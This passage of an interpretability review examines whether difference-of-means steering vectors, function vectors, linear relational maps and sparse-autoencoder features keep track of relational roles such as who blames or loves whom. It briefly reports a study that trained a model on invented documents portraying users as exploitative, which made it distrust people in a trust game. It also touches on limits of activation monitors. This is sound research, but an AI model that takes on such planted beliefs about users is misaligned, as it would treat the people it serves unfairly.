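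Steering with a vector for blame could increase blame without controlling who blames whom. Suppose a researcher averages a model's activations over chats in which the user blames the assistant and subtracts the average for neutral chats, then does the same for chats in which the assistant blames the user. The resulting vectors are p + d and p − d, where p is the part they share and d is the part that changes sign when the roles swap. If p is much longer than d, adding either vector mainly increases blame by either party. Subtracting the second vector from the first leaves 2d, which separates the roles, but adding it might have little effect in a conversation without blame.

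### Whether steering needs roles at all

Perhaps a steering vector needs no argument structure, because the model supplies it. The trust matrix supports this view, and so does another result from Xing and colleagues. When they added emotion vectors from written stories to photographs, the added emotion rose about as much as it did with vectors from photographs (6.07 compared with 5.34 on RAF-DB), although the two kinds of vector had an average cosine of only 0.24. The stories were about other characters, yet the model attributed the emotion to the person in the photograph. This is enough for many purposes, such as making a love story warmer when the user is happy to let the model decide who loves whom.

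The model can supply roles only when the context settles them. If a user writes "Priya and I disagree about who deleted the file", adding a blame vector to the whole message doesn't indicate who should blame whom. Adding it only at "Priya" doesn't either, because Priya could be either blaming someone or being blamed. The leak in the photograph test suggests that an added emotion can also spread to people the researcher didn't intend to affect.

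Some attitudes also depend on the other party in ways that a general emotion vector may not capture. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents that describe most users of AI assistants as exploiting others. In a game, the model had $10 and could send some of it to another player, who received three times the amount and might return part of it. When the record showed little money coming back, these models sent an average of $0.08 if a person decided how much to return, but $7.19 if a random device with the same record decided. Models trained on documents about helpful users were more trusting, and steering with emotion directions left this difference in trust largely intact. In a second model, OLMo, the distrust also depended on the other party, but the contrast between person and device was weaker.

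A researcher could test this directly by adding a blame vector to many two-person stories like the crash story and counting who blames whom, then swapping the names and counting again. If the model supplies the roles, steering should make blame more common without changing the ratio between the two directions of blame. If the vector consistently shifts that ratio, for example towards the first person named, it contains a default role.

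If the model does supply the roles, this helps with steering but not with monitoring. After a researcher adds a vector, the remaining layers can combine it with the names and events in the text. A monitor's score is computed from one layer, so later layers can't add the roles to it.

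## Vectors extracted from directed mappings

Averaging over a contrast set that contains both "Ana loves Ben" and "Ben loves Ana" loses who loves whom, because the two orders cancel. If every example has the same order, the average should keep it. The best evidence for this comes from *function vectors*, which make a language model apply a mapping, such as from a word to its opposite, to a new input.

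### Averaging examples of a task

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", it will usually continue with "dirty", even though the prompt doesn't mention opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a vector that represents the task. They averaged the activations at the last token of many such prompts, each with different words, then added the average to the activation at the end of a prompt with one word and no examples. With an average from antonym prompts, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gave the right antonym 24.3 percent of the time.

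They obtained a stronger vector from the outputs of attention heads:

1. Average each head's output at the last token over prompts with correct examples.
2. Make a second set of prompts that pair the inputs with random outputs, so that the examples no longer show a task.
3. While the model processes one of these shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
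4. Keep the heads with the largest average rise across many tasks (10 of the 448 in GPT-J). For any one task, the sum of their averages is the function vector.

Across six tasks, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for the plain average. Llama 2 70B improved from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These figures cover only the words that each model gets right when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued "When I think of x, I usually" with the antonym of x 61 percent of the time when the antonym vector was added, and never without it.

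The words in the examples average out, as names do in a balanced contrast set, and the mapping remains. But antonyms can't show whether the mapping's direction remains too, because "hot" and "cold" are each other's opposites. The country-capital mapping does have a direction, but a vector could produce the right answers just by making the model name a capital city. When Todd and colleagues translated the country-capital vector into vocabulary, the top words were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They then built a substitute vector that matched the original only in its top 100 words. The substitute reached 58.1 percent accuracy, compared with 83.2 percent for the original, so the type of answer may explain much of the effect. For antonyms, a similar substitute reached only 4.8 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for the original.

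### The same pairs in both directions

Two other tasks provide a better test. One maps an item to the next in a familiar sequence, such as Monday to Tuesday, and the other uses the same pairs in reverse. Inputs and outputs are the same kind of thing, just as Ana and Ben are both people, so the type of answer doesn't reveal the direction. Todd and colleagues give these examples from GPT-J:

| Input | No vector | "Next" vector | "Previous" vector |
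|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Sunday | Monday | Saturday |
| December | December | January | November |
| z | z | a | y |
| seven | eight | eight | six |
| Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Sunday |

Each vector is an average over many prompts, yet the two steer the model in opposite directions. Averaging each task separately preserves the direction of the mapping, which a researcher would lose by pooling both tasks into one set of texts about "neighbouring items". This is strong evidence that averaging does not always remove relational structure.

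The vector preserves the direction of the relation, from the given item to the answer. It does not contain any particular item, since it is the same for Monday and for December. The prompt supplies one item, and the model has to find the other.

Adding a fixed vector can't turn every word into its opposite. If adding v turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", adding it twice would lead back to "big", so v would have to be zero. The model must therefore find the opposite itself after the researcher adds the vector. Function vectors also lose nearly all their effect when researchers add them in the late layers, which suggests that they trigger a computation in the layers that follow.

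Some of these vectors can also change which item the model works on. Todd and colleagues built vectors for copying the first item of a list, copying the last item, and naming the capital of the first country in a list. They added the last-copy vector to the first-capital vector and subtracted the first-copy vector. The result made GPT-J name the capital of the last country 60 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a vector built directly from examples of that task. The same arithmetic worked poorly for antonyms (7 percent) and for translation into French (6 percent). Where it works, the difference between two averages acts as a direction for "use the last item instead of the first". However, this direction selects a position in a list, not a role in a relation, such as lover or beloved.

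### What changes with the format

A function vector also contains details of the prompts used to extract it. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested seven relational concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. They presented each concept as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

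Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. But in Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine of 0.90, even when they came from different concepts. The format therefore affected the vectors more than the concept did.

The researchers then changed how they selected attention heads, choosing those whose outputs were more similar when two prompts shared a concept, whatever the prompts' format. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a *concept vector*, though researchers also use that term for vectors built by subtracting averages. These vectors grouped mainly by concept, and their average cosine within a format was only 0.55. In every model, none of the five best heads for concept vectors was among the five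 best for function vectors, and in Llama 3.1 70B the top 100 heads for each had only six in common.

To compare the vectors in steering, the researchers mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French and ended the prompt with a new word. After "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation. The table shows how the antonym vectors changed the probability of the next token, in percentage points:

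| Format of the examples behind the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", and in the multiple-choice prompts a bracket comes before each answer's letter. Function vectors generally had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had more consistent effects when they didn't. But concept vectors needed the task to be in the prompt already. An earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), compared the two on prompts without examples. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors produced the right answer 58 percent of the time, and concept vectors 2 percent.

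The seven concepts don't include both a mapping and its reverse, such as present to past and past to present, so a concept vector might represent "tense" without representing which tense is the input. The 2025 study did include "next" and "previous", in familiar sequences and in puzzles where the answer is the letter or word just before or after a marker. The researchers found no stable vector for these concepts. The best head's outputs had a correlation of 0.16 with the concept, compared with 0.75 for antonyms, categories and translation. The model still answered 98 percent of the sequence questions and 62 percent of the puzzles correctly.

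This could mean that averaging preserves a mapping's direction only in a form tied to one kind of prompt. However, finding the letter after a marker and naming the day after Monday differ much more than an English antonym question and a French one, so the change of task may be the obstacle instead. Testing present-to-past and past-to-present mappings in the same three formats would distinguish these explanations.

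### Rewording the prompt

Smaller changes in the prompt matter less. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used 12 tasks, each with eight wordings, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Taking a vector from one wording and testing it on another gave 4,032 combinations. These vectors are differences of means in the usual sense, since Nadaf averaged activations at the last token of prompts with correct examples and subtracted the average for prompts with incorrect ones. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B:

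| Task | Same wording (percent) | Other wordings (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Antonym | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Past tense | 89.2 | 79.3 |
| Capital of a country | 66.5 | 63.2 |
| English to Spanish | 83.3 | 65.6 |

The cosine between two vectors barely predicted how well one would work in place of the other. After Nadaf controlled for the task, the cosine explained at most an additional 1.1 percent of the variation in accuracy. Nearly orthogonal function vectors could therefore still have similar effects, and the bracket in the "salty" example is better evidence of a dependence on format than the cosines are.

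The transfer results are weaker evidence about direction than their number suggests. Every wording names the task, as in "The capital of X is", so the prompt already specifies which way the mapping runs. The vectors raised accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points on average, depending on the model, but they may have done so by strengthening an instruction already in the prompt. None of the 12 tasks is the reverse of another, so Nadaf's study can't distinguish a vector for "country to capital" from one for "countries and capitals".

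### Why a matrix can keep the pairs

With a function vector, the model itself finds the other filler. Another approach describes that step with a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another.

Suppose Ana loves Ben, Ben loves Cleo, and Cleo loves Ana. Let their vectors be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting each lover's vector from the beloved's gives (−1, 1, 0), (0, −1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), which average to zero. No single vector added to a lover's vector can give the right beloved every time. This matrix can:

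$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying W by Ana's vector gives the first column, (0, 1, 0), which is Ben's vector. Multiplying it by Ben's vector gives the second column, which is Cleo's. We can score a statement by multiplying W by the lover's vector and taking the dot product of the result with the beloved's vector. "Ana loves Ben" then scores 1 and "Ben loves Ana" scores 0.

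The matrix is a sum of tensor products, Ben⊗Ana + Cleo⊗Ben + Ana⊗Cleo. Each product pairs a lover with the right beloved before the addition, so the sum keeps the pairs. Averaging would only divide the matrix's entries by three. The average difference loses the pairs because it equals the average beloved minus the average lover, which is the same whoever loves whom.

The price is size. For activations with 4,096 entries, a full matrix has nearly 17 million numbers.

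### Linear relational embeddings

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether language models look up facts in roughly this way. A *linear relational embedding* approximates the lookup as

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

where s is the activation at the subject, such as "Miles Davis", in a middle layer, and o is the final activation, from which the model produces the object, "trumpet". The matrix W describes how small changes in s change o, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The offset b is also an average over the examples, and β is a scaling factor.

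The researchers tested 47 relations and counted how often the formula predicted the same first token as the model for new subjects. In GPT-J, the two matched for most subjects in 48 percent of the relations. Average agreement across all relations was 59 percent, but it fell to 17 percent when β was set to zero, which removes the matrix and gives every subject the same answer. Replacing the matrix with the average difference between object and subject activations also worked less well, as one would expect from the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo.

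The offset still matters. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) combined the offset from one relation with the matrix term from another in OLMo-3-7B. The first two rows cover 22 countries whose capital isn't the largest city, and the other two cover 24 athletes.

| Offset from | Correct with its own matrix term | Correct with the other relation's | Correct with the offset alone |
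|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position played | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport played | 22 | 21 | 6 |

With the capital offset, the formula produced the capital as often with the matrix term for largest cities as with the one for capitals. The averaged offset therefore selects the relation, and the matrix term adds information about the particular subject. Like a function vector, the offset is an average that determines what to look up.

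A researcher can also run the map backwards. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used an approximate inverse of W to turn an object into a direction for subjects:

$$v_o \propto W^{\dagger}(o - b)$$

For "France" in the relation "is located in the country of", this method gives a direction on which Paris should score high and Berlin low. In Llama 2 7B, such directions identified the right object for 81 percent of subjects, compared with 70 percent for directions made by averaging the subjects' activations. Subtracting the direction for the original object and adding another changed the model's preferred answer in 78 percent of cases, against 55 percent with averaging. The comparison may be unfair to difference of means, since nothing was subtracted from the averages.

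Each of these directions has one slot already filled, so it represents a one-place property such as "located in France". For loving, the inverse would give a separate direction for each person loved, such as "loves Ben" or "loves Cleo". Only the matrix would represent the relation between any two people.

### Which relations fit

The formula also works unevenly in newer models. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found that it agreed with the model on 87.5 percent of countries' capitals but only 7.5 percent of people's fathers. To explain the difference, they measured how strongly the subject's activation favours the model's answer when the prompt says only that the subject "is known for" something. Across 28 relations, the formula tended to work better when this measure was higher (rank correlation 0.74). Apparently, a country's activation makes its capital more prominent than a person's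 activation makes their father.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear maps from subjects to the model's vectors for the answers, instead of deriving the maps from a few examples. It scored the maps by averaging one divided by the rank of the right answer, so a perfect score is 1 and always ranking the right answer second gives 0.5. At the best layer, the score was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. Most of the relevant information is therefore linear to some degree, even where it isn't precise enough to rank the right answer first.

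Relations whose answers are people's names are among the worst for the original formula. Hernandez and colleagues found that it matched GPT-J's answers at most 6 percent of the time for companies' chief executives, although GPT-J could name 69 of them correctly. They suggest that there may be too many possible names for a linear code in one layer. The answer to whom someone loves, blames or trusts is also a person, but a story usually narrows the choice to a few.

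### Why loving is harder than naming capitals

A country has one capital, but Ana may love several people or nobody. In principle, the matrix can represent either case. The first column of W could be (0, 1, 1) if Ana loves both Ben and Cleo, and all zeros if she loves nobody. But a test that takes the most probable next word always returns one name. A researcher would need a threshold for each person, and examples in which the right answer is "no one".

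The larger difference is that a model learns capitals in training but can get whom Ana loves only from the text. A matrix that stored "Ana loves Ben" would be wrong for a text in which she loves Dan. To work across texts, the matrix would have to extract the person Ana loves from an activation that already combines information about both people, as the probes for the subject of a sentence do. If the activation at "Ana" contains only a tag or pointer, the matrix can't supply Ben's name without the activation at "Ben".

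*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) extends the definition to facts in the prompt. The subject can be a whole text, such as "Today I'm happy", and the relation can be a question about it, such as whether the statement is positive. Rohweder and colleagues report in their summary of the paper that its results vary across models, layers and phrasings. The framework could also cover "Ana loves Ben" followed by "Whom does Ana love?", but it would need a separate map for each question, and the map for the question about Ana wouldn't necessarily work for the same question about Cleo.

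A function vector for loving avoids some of these problems, because the model can look up the names itself. A researcher could write prompts in which each example states a fact and then gives the lover followed by the beloved, as in "Ana loves Ben. Ana: Ben" and "Dan is loved by Cleo. Cleo: Dan". The passives would keep the roles from always matching the order of the names. A second set of prompts would give the beloved followed by the lover. The researcher could then test the vectors from both sets on a text such as "Eve loves Finn, and Finn loves Gus. Finn:". Adding the first vector should produce "Gus", and adding the second should produce "Eve". Because Finn is both a lover and a beloved, only the direction of the mapping determines the answer.

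Success would show that an averaged vector can encode the difference between loving and being loved. But the vector wouldn't give a monitor a score for who loves whom, because it would be the same for every pair of people. The researcher would have to choose a name, add the vector and read the model's answer, which is much like asking the model a question.

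## Sparse autoencoders and role-specific features

Researchers compute a difference-of-means direction by sorting texts into groups and averaging the activations in each group. If a group includes both orders of the two parties, information about their roles cancels in the average. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of features without groups or labels, so it might keep that information.

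The way autoencoders learn makes this plausible. Let u again be the part that the activations for "Ana loves Ben" and "Ben loves Ana" share, and d the part that changes sign between them and cancels in an average. Training an autoencoder reduces the squared error on each activation separately. If the same features are equally active for both sentences, the best possible reconstruction of both is u, which leaves an error of |d|² for each. Squared errors can't cancel, so ignoring roles always increases the total reconstruction error.

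That added error may be small, though. If the two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.9, d contributes only 5 percent of their squared length. With a limited number of features, training may reduce total error more by adding features for something else.

### Three ways to divide up a sentence

A dictionary could have one feature for each word, one for each word in each role, or one for each whole statement. The table shows how many features each scheme needs for Zhang and McCoy's sentences, which combine 5 verbs with 77 nouns that can each be the subject or the object.

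| One feature per | "Ana loves Ben" | "Ben loves Ana" | Features needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Ana, loving, Ben | Ana, loving, Ben | 82 |
| Word in a role | Ana as subject, loving, Ben as object | Ben as subject, loving, Ana as object | 159 |
| Statement | "Ana loves Ben" | "Ben loves Ana" | 29,645 |

With one feature per word, a role-swapped pair looks identical. Using a feature for each word in each role, or for each whole statement, would distinguish the pair. With 10,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, a dictionary would need 21,000 features for words in roles and 100 billion for statements. A typical autoencoder for a language model has hundreds of thousands to millions of features, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), so it could have a feature for every noun in each role, but not for every possible statement.

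Features that encode a word and its role can still leave a longer text ambiguous. "Ana loves Ben and Cleo blames Dan" would activate the same six features as "Ana blames Dan and Cleo loves Ben". Tying the roles to the verb, as in "Ana as the one who loves", separates these two sentences, but then 10,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs with two roles each require 20 million features.

Fewer features could be enough at the word for each person. At a second mention of Ana, the activation could contain one feature for Ana and another for "the one who loves", and the two would be linked by occurring at the same token. Zhang and McCoy's vocabulary would then need only 84 features, one for each of the 77 nouns, 5 verbs and 2 roles. This doesn't work at the full stop, where one activation has to represent both people.

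### Dictionaries for a fixed set of sentences

Zhang and McCoy built three kinds of autoencoder for each of their six models, from the same activations and sentence vectors as their probes.

The *top-k* autoencoders learned without labels. They have 1,024 to 4,096 features and keep only the k most active for each sentence, with k between 8 and 128. The *supervised* ones have 159 features, and an extra term in training pushes each towards an assigned concept, such as "actor as subject". Zhang and McCoy calculated the 159 features of the *constructed* ones from their tensor product encoder, without training an autoencoder, so that each feature measures how strongly the activation ties a given word to a given role.

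A feature's score is the chance that it is more active on a random sentence with its concept than on a random sentence without it (the AUC). Features in the top-k autoencoders have no predefined concept, so each was assigned the one of the 159 concepts that it detected best in the training sentences. The table gives the average score in percent and, in brackets, the percentage of the variation between sentences that the autoencoder reproduced.

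| Model | Top-k | Supervised | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.52 (98.0) | 99.99 (96.8) | 99.77 (92.9) |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.63 (98.9) | 97.26 (98.7) | 99.98 (96.8) |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.84 (97.9) | 99.40 (96.5) | 99.53 (91.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.11 (97.1) | 99.78 (99.8) | 94.92 (99.3) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 93.97 (98.4) | 99.85 (98.9) | 99.32 (98.2) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.94 (99.0) | 99.45 (99.1) | 99.92 (98.5) |

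The top-k scores for the three language models seem to show that an autoencoder can discover roles without labels. But a feature that ignores roles would also score very well. Suppose a feature is equally active whenever the actor appears, as subject or object, and its assigned concept is "actor as subject". Among the sentences without that concept, only 1 in 77 has the actor as object. The feature is right in every comparison with the other 76, and a tie counts as half right, so its score is

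$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{77} = 99.35\%$$

A dictionary of such features plus five perfect verb features would average 99.37 percent. Every top-k autoencoder scored below that, so the scores don't show whether the autoencoders' features distinguish subjects from objects.

The score would be much more informative if it covered only sentences that contain the noun in question. A feature for "actor as subject" would then score 100 percent, while a feature for "actor" in any role would score about 50 percent. Zhang and McCoy's sentences include all the necessary pairs, so this would require no new data.

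The reconstructions are better evidence that the top-k autoencoders retain roles. Features that ignore roles lose all of d, which accounts for half of the variation due to the nouns in the tensor product model if the two role vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The top-k autoencoders lost at most 3 percent of all variation. This isn't conclusive, because d may be a much smaller share in a real model. A good reconstruction also doesn't require a separate feature for each role, since one feature for "actor" could be strongly active for subjects and weakly active for objects.

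The choice of concepts also matters. Zhang and McCoy decided in advance that the right features were words in roles, and didn't score the dictionaries against words without roles or whole statements. They also averaged over features rather than concepts, so several of the 4,096 features for Qwen3-8B could share one concept while other concepts have none, and the average would not show it.

Their sentences are also unusually favourable to role-specific features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reports that this kind of training reliably recovers features that are sparse and independent of one another. The set combines every subject with every object, so subject and object are independent. In ordinary text, doctors treat patients far more often than patients treat doctors, so an autoencoder might learn a feature for the typical pair. Since all the sentences are active,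 an "actor as subject" feature could again mean "actor mentioned first".

Even in this setting, Zhang and McCoy had to restart unused features repeatedly during training to obtain ones such as "doctor as subject". For the language models, they selected the top-k autoencoders with the highest feature scores on validation sentences. For the embedding models, they chose autoencoders that balanced sparsity and reconstruction, which may partly explain those models' lower scores.

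### Echoes and missing combinations

Even a dictionary that keeps roles can be hard to use. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, consider a network that represents an ordered pair of vectors x and y by transforming each with its own matrix:

$$r = M_1x + M_2y$$

If x and y are each built from the same m features, an autoencoder will probably find 2m directions, M₁v and M₂v for every feature v. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates *echo features*. "Ana as subject" and "Ana as object" are one such pair, but an ordinary dictionary lists them as two unrelated features. A researcher who finds the first and labels it "Ana" could overlook every sentence where someone loves her.

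One proposal is to look for a single matrix that maps many features onto their echoes. Such a matrix would be strong evidence that echoes exist, and researchers could use it to organise the dictionary.

Binding by multiplication could create many more features. If both vectors are sums of several features, their product has a term for every pair, so 1,000 features allow up to a million combinations. Wattenberg and Viégas point to an earlier dictionary with one feature for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for prepositions in general. Other combinations may be too rare for an autoencoder to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", which might have no feature even if "inspiring" and "architecture" each have one. For relations, a dictionary might have a feature for parents who blame teachers but none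 for surgeons who blame nurses.

Links between tokens are even harder to interpret. If a model connects Alice to France with matching binding IDs, the ID at "France" means only "first pair", so someone reading the texts in which it is active won't find a common subject.

Echoes could also explain why a direction that detects something well can be bad at changing it. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's activation to each token:

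$$t'_i = t_i + M\,t_{i-1}$$

Let v be the direction for toxic text. A researcher who reads activations only at a harmless last word will find the direction Mv, which indicates that the previous word was toxic. Subtracting Mv may have little effect if the next word depends mainly on v. Wattenberg and Viégas describe these arguments as conjectural and base them on idealised networks.

### Tests of how features combine

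Several later studies bear on these conjectures, though none tests roles directly. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) checked whether features simply add up when words combine. They took sentences such as "This is a shovel" and inserted up to five adjectives, as in "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active at "shovel" should stay active. But typically 20 to 60 percent of them switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. The study used 200 nouns with their adjectives, several kinds of autoencoder, and models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

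Some of this loss may be confined to particular layers. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60 percent of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, so the model might already have used their information before they disappeared. The loss might also occur because a specific feature, such as "yellow shovel", replaces the general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because features disappeared at similar rates in autoencoders designed to reduce such replacement.

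For roles, their result mainly shows the need for controls. If swapping Ana and Ben changes a third of the active features, those features don't necessarily represent roles, because adding the word "yellow" can change as many. A researcher would have to find features that track which person is the lover across many sentences and stay the same when rewording leaves the roles unchanged.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) describes features whose meaning depends on the text, somewhat like a binding tag. The features studied are from Gemma 2 2B and are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Many come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. In one text, one member of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two were active on healthcare and a press conference.

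The researchers steered the model towards one feature or the other and used another language model to judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For eleven of these pairs, the judging model labelled 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. The usual way of naming features, by looking for what many texts have in common, would therefore miss what these features do. Sun and colleagues suggest that these features may mark which topic is currently active, but don't claim to have found a binding mechanism.

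There is also evidence that the texts that activate a feature often don't reveal its effects. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that describes what activates a feature and what changes when someone intervenes on it. For 70.7 percent of the features with reliable descriptions of both, the two descriptions differed in meaning. Echoes would produce such differences, but there are simpler explanations. For example, a feature that is active on "Dear" at the start of a letter might reasonably make a name more likely.

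### Detecting concepts with one feature

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that difference of means detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders, but the size of the gap depended largely on how they chose the autoencoder feature. Difference of means had an average AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.695 for the feature whose description matched the concept. When they used labelled examples to choose the feature instead, the average AUC rose to 0.917. The autoencoder therefore usually had a feature that detected the concept fairly well, but choosing by description often selected a different one.

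These figures provide little evidence about roles. The concepts come from descriptions of features in Gemma Scope, Google's collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, and many of those descriptions are about particular words or tokens. If Gemma Scope has no feature for "the one who gets the blame", the test could not have included that concept.

Testing one feature at a time can also underrate a dictionary that splits a concept by role. Suppose a dictionary represented loving only through features such as "Ana as the one who loves", one for each of 77 equally common lovers. Each feature would miss 76 of every 77 loving sentences, for an AUC of about 0.51, although together the features would detect loving perfectly and identify the lover. A fair comparison would allow combinations of features and include role-swapped sentences.

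Researchers can also assign features to labeled concepts during training. *AlignSAE* (2025) trains an autoencoder for GPT-2 with one reserved feature for each relation and at least 10,000 unreserved ones. The autoencoder's input is the activation at the end of a question, and it is trained to make the reserved feature for the correct relation the most active. A reserved feature for loving would identify the relation in a question about Ana and Ben, but the labels wouldn't require it to distinguish who loves whom. Any information about the people would have to be in the unreserved features.

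### Features for a name in a grammatical role

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) comes closest to testing whether role-specific features affect a model's answers. It uses GPT-2 Small and prompts such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Munigety trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on the activations at the last word of 2,000 such prompts, with names drawn from a set of 16.

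Every name had a feature that was strongly active when that person was the recipient (30 to 52 on average) and barely active when the same person was the giver (0 to 7). These features contribute to the model's answer. Removing one lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.67 on a logarithmic scale, which roughly halves the odds in that name's favour, and had almost no effect on prompts with other recipients.

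But the feature described as "Mary as recipient" could equally mean "the next word is Mary", because the recipient is always the next word in these prompts. A prompt such as "Tom gave a book to Mary. The person who gave it was" would distinguish the two, because Mary is still the recipient but the next word should be "Tom". If the feature is no longer active at the end of that prompt, it probably represents the next word and not the role.

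When Munigety removed the 15 most selective features together, the model still answered 98 percent of prompts correctly. Munigety concludes that the model has other ways to find the recipient. The evidence for this is limited because the ten most selective features belong to ten different names, so most of the 15 were probably irrelevant to any one prompt. Removing every feature associated with one name, such as Mary, would be a more direct test.

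The features also depended on the training prompts. Eight new names had no features of their own. Three shared features responded to them instead, including one that covered Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate and so couldn't identify which of them received the book. When Munigety changed the wording to "it was Tom who handed a book to", the original features remained active, but removing one lowered the preference by only 0.42, compared with 0.89 for the old wording in the same series of tests. A monitor based on such a feature could keep working after the feature has lost much of its influence on the answer.

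No published study appears to have causally tested autoencoder features for who acts and who is acted on in ordinary text. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* applies a causal framework to autoencoder features, but number is a property of a single noun. Swapping "the doctor" and "the nurse" in a sentence changes their roles but leaves both nouns singular.

An existing dictionary such as Gemma Scope would be enough for a first test. A researcher could collect sentences from books and news in which either party could plausibly fill either role, and write a second version of each with the parties swapped. Using the sentences for half of the verbs, they could look for features that activate on the person who acts, whether the sentence is active or passive. In sentences with the other verbs, they could then swap the values of those features between the two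 people and ask the model who did what. If the features encode the roles, the model's answers should reverse. As a control, swapping other features that are equally active should leave the answers unchanged.
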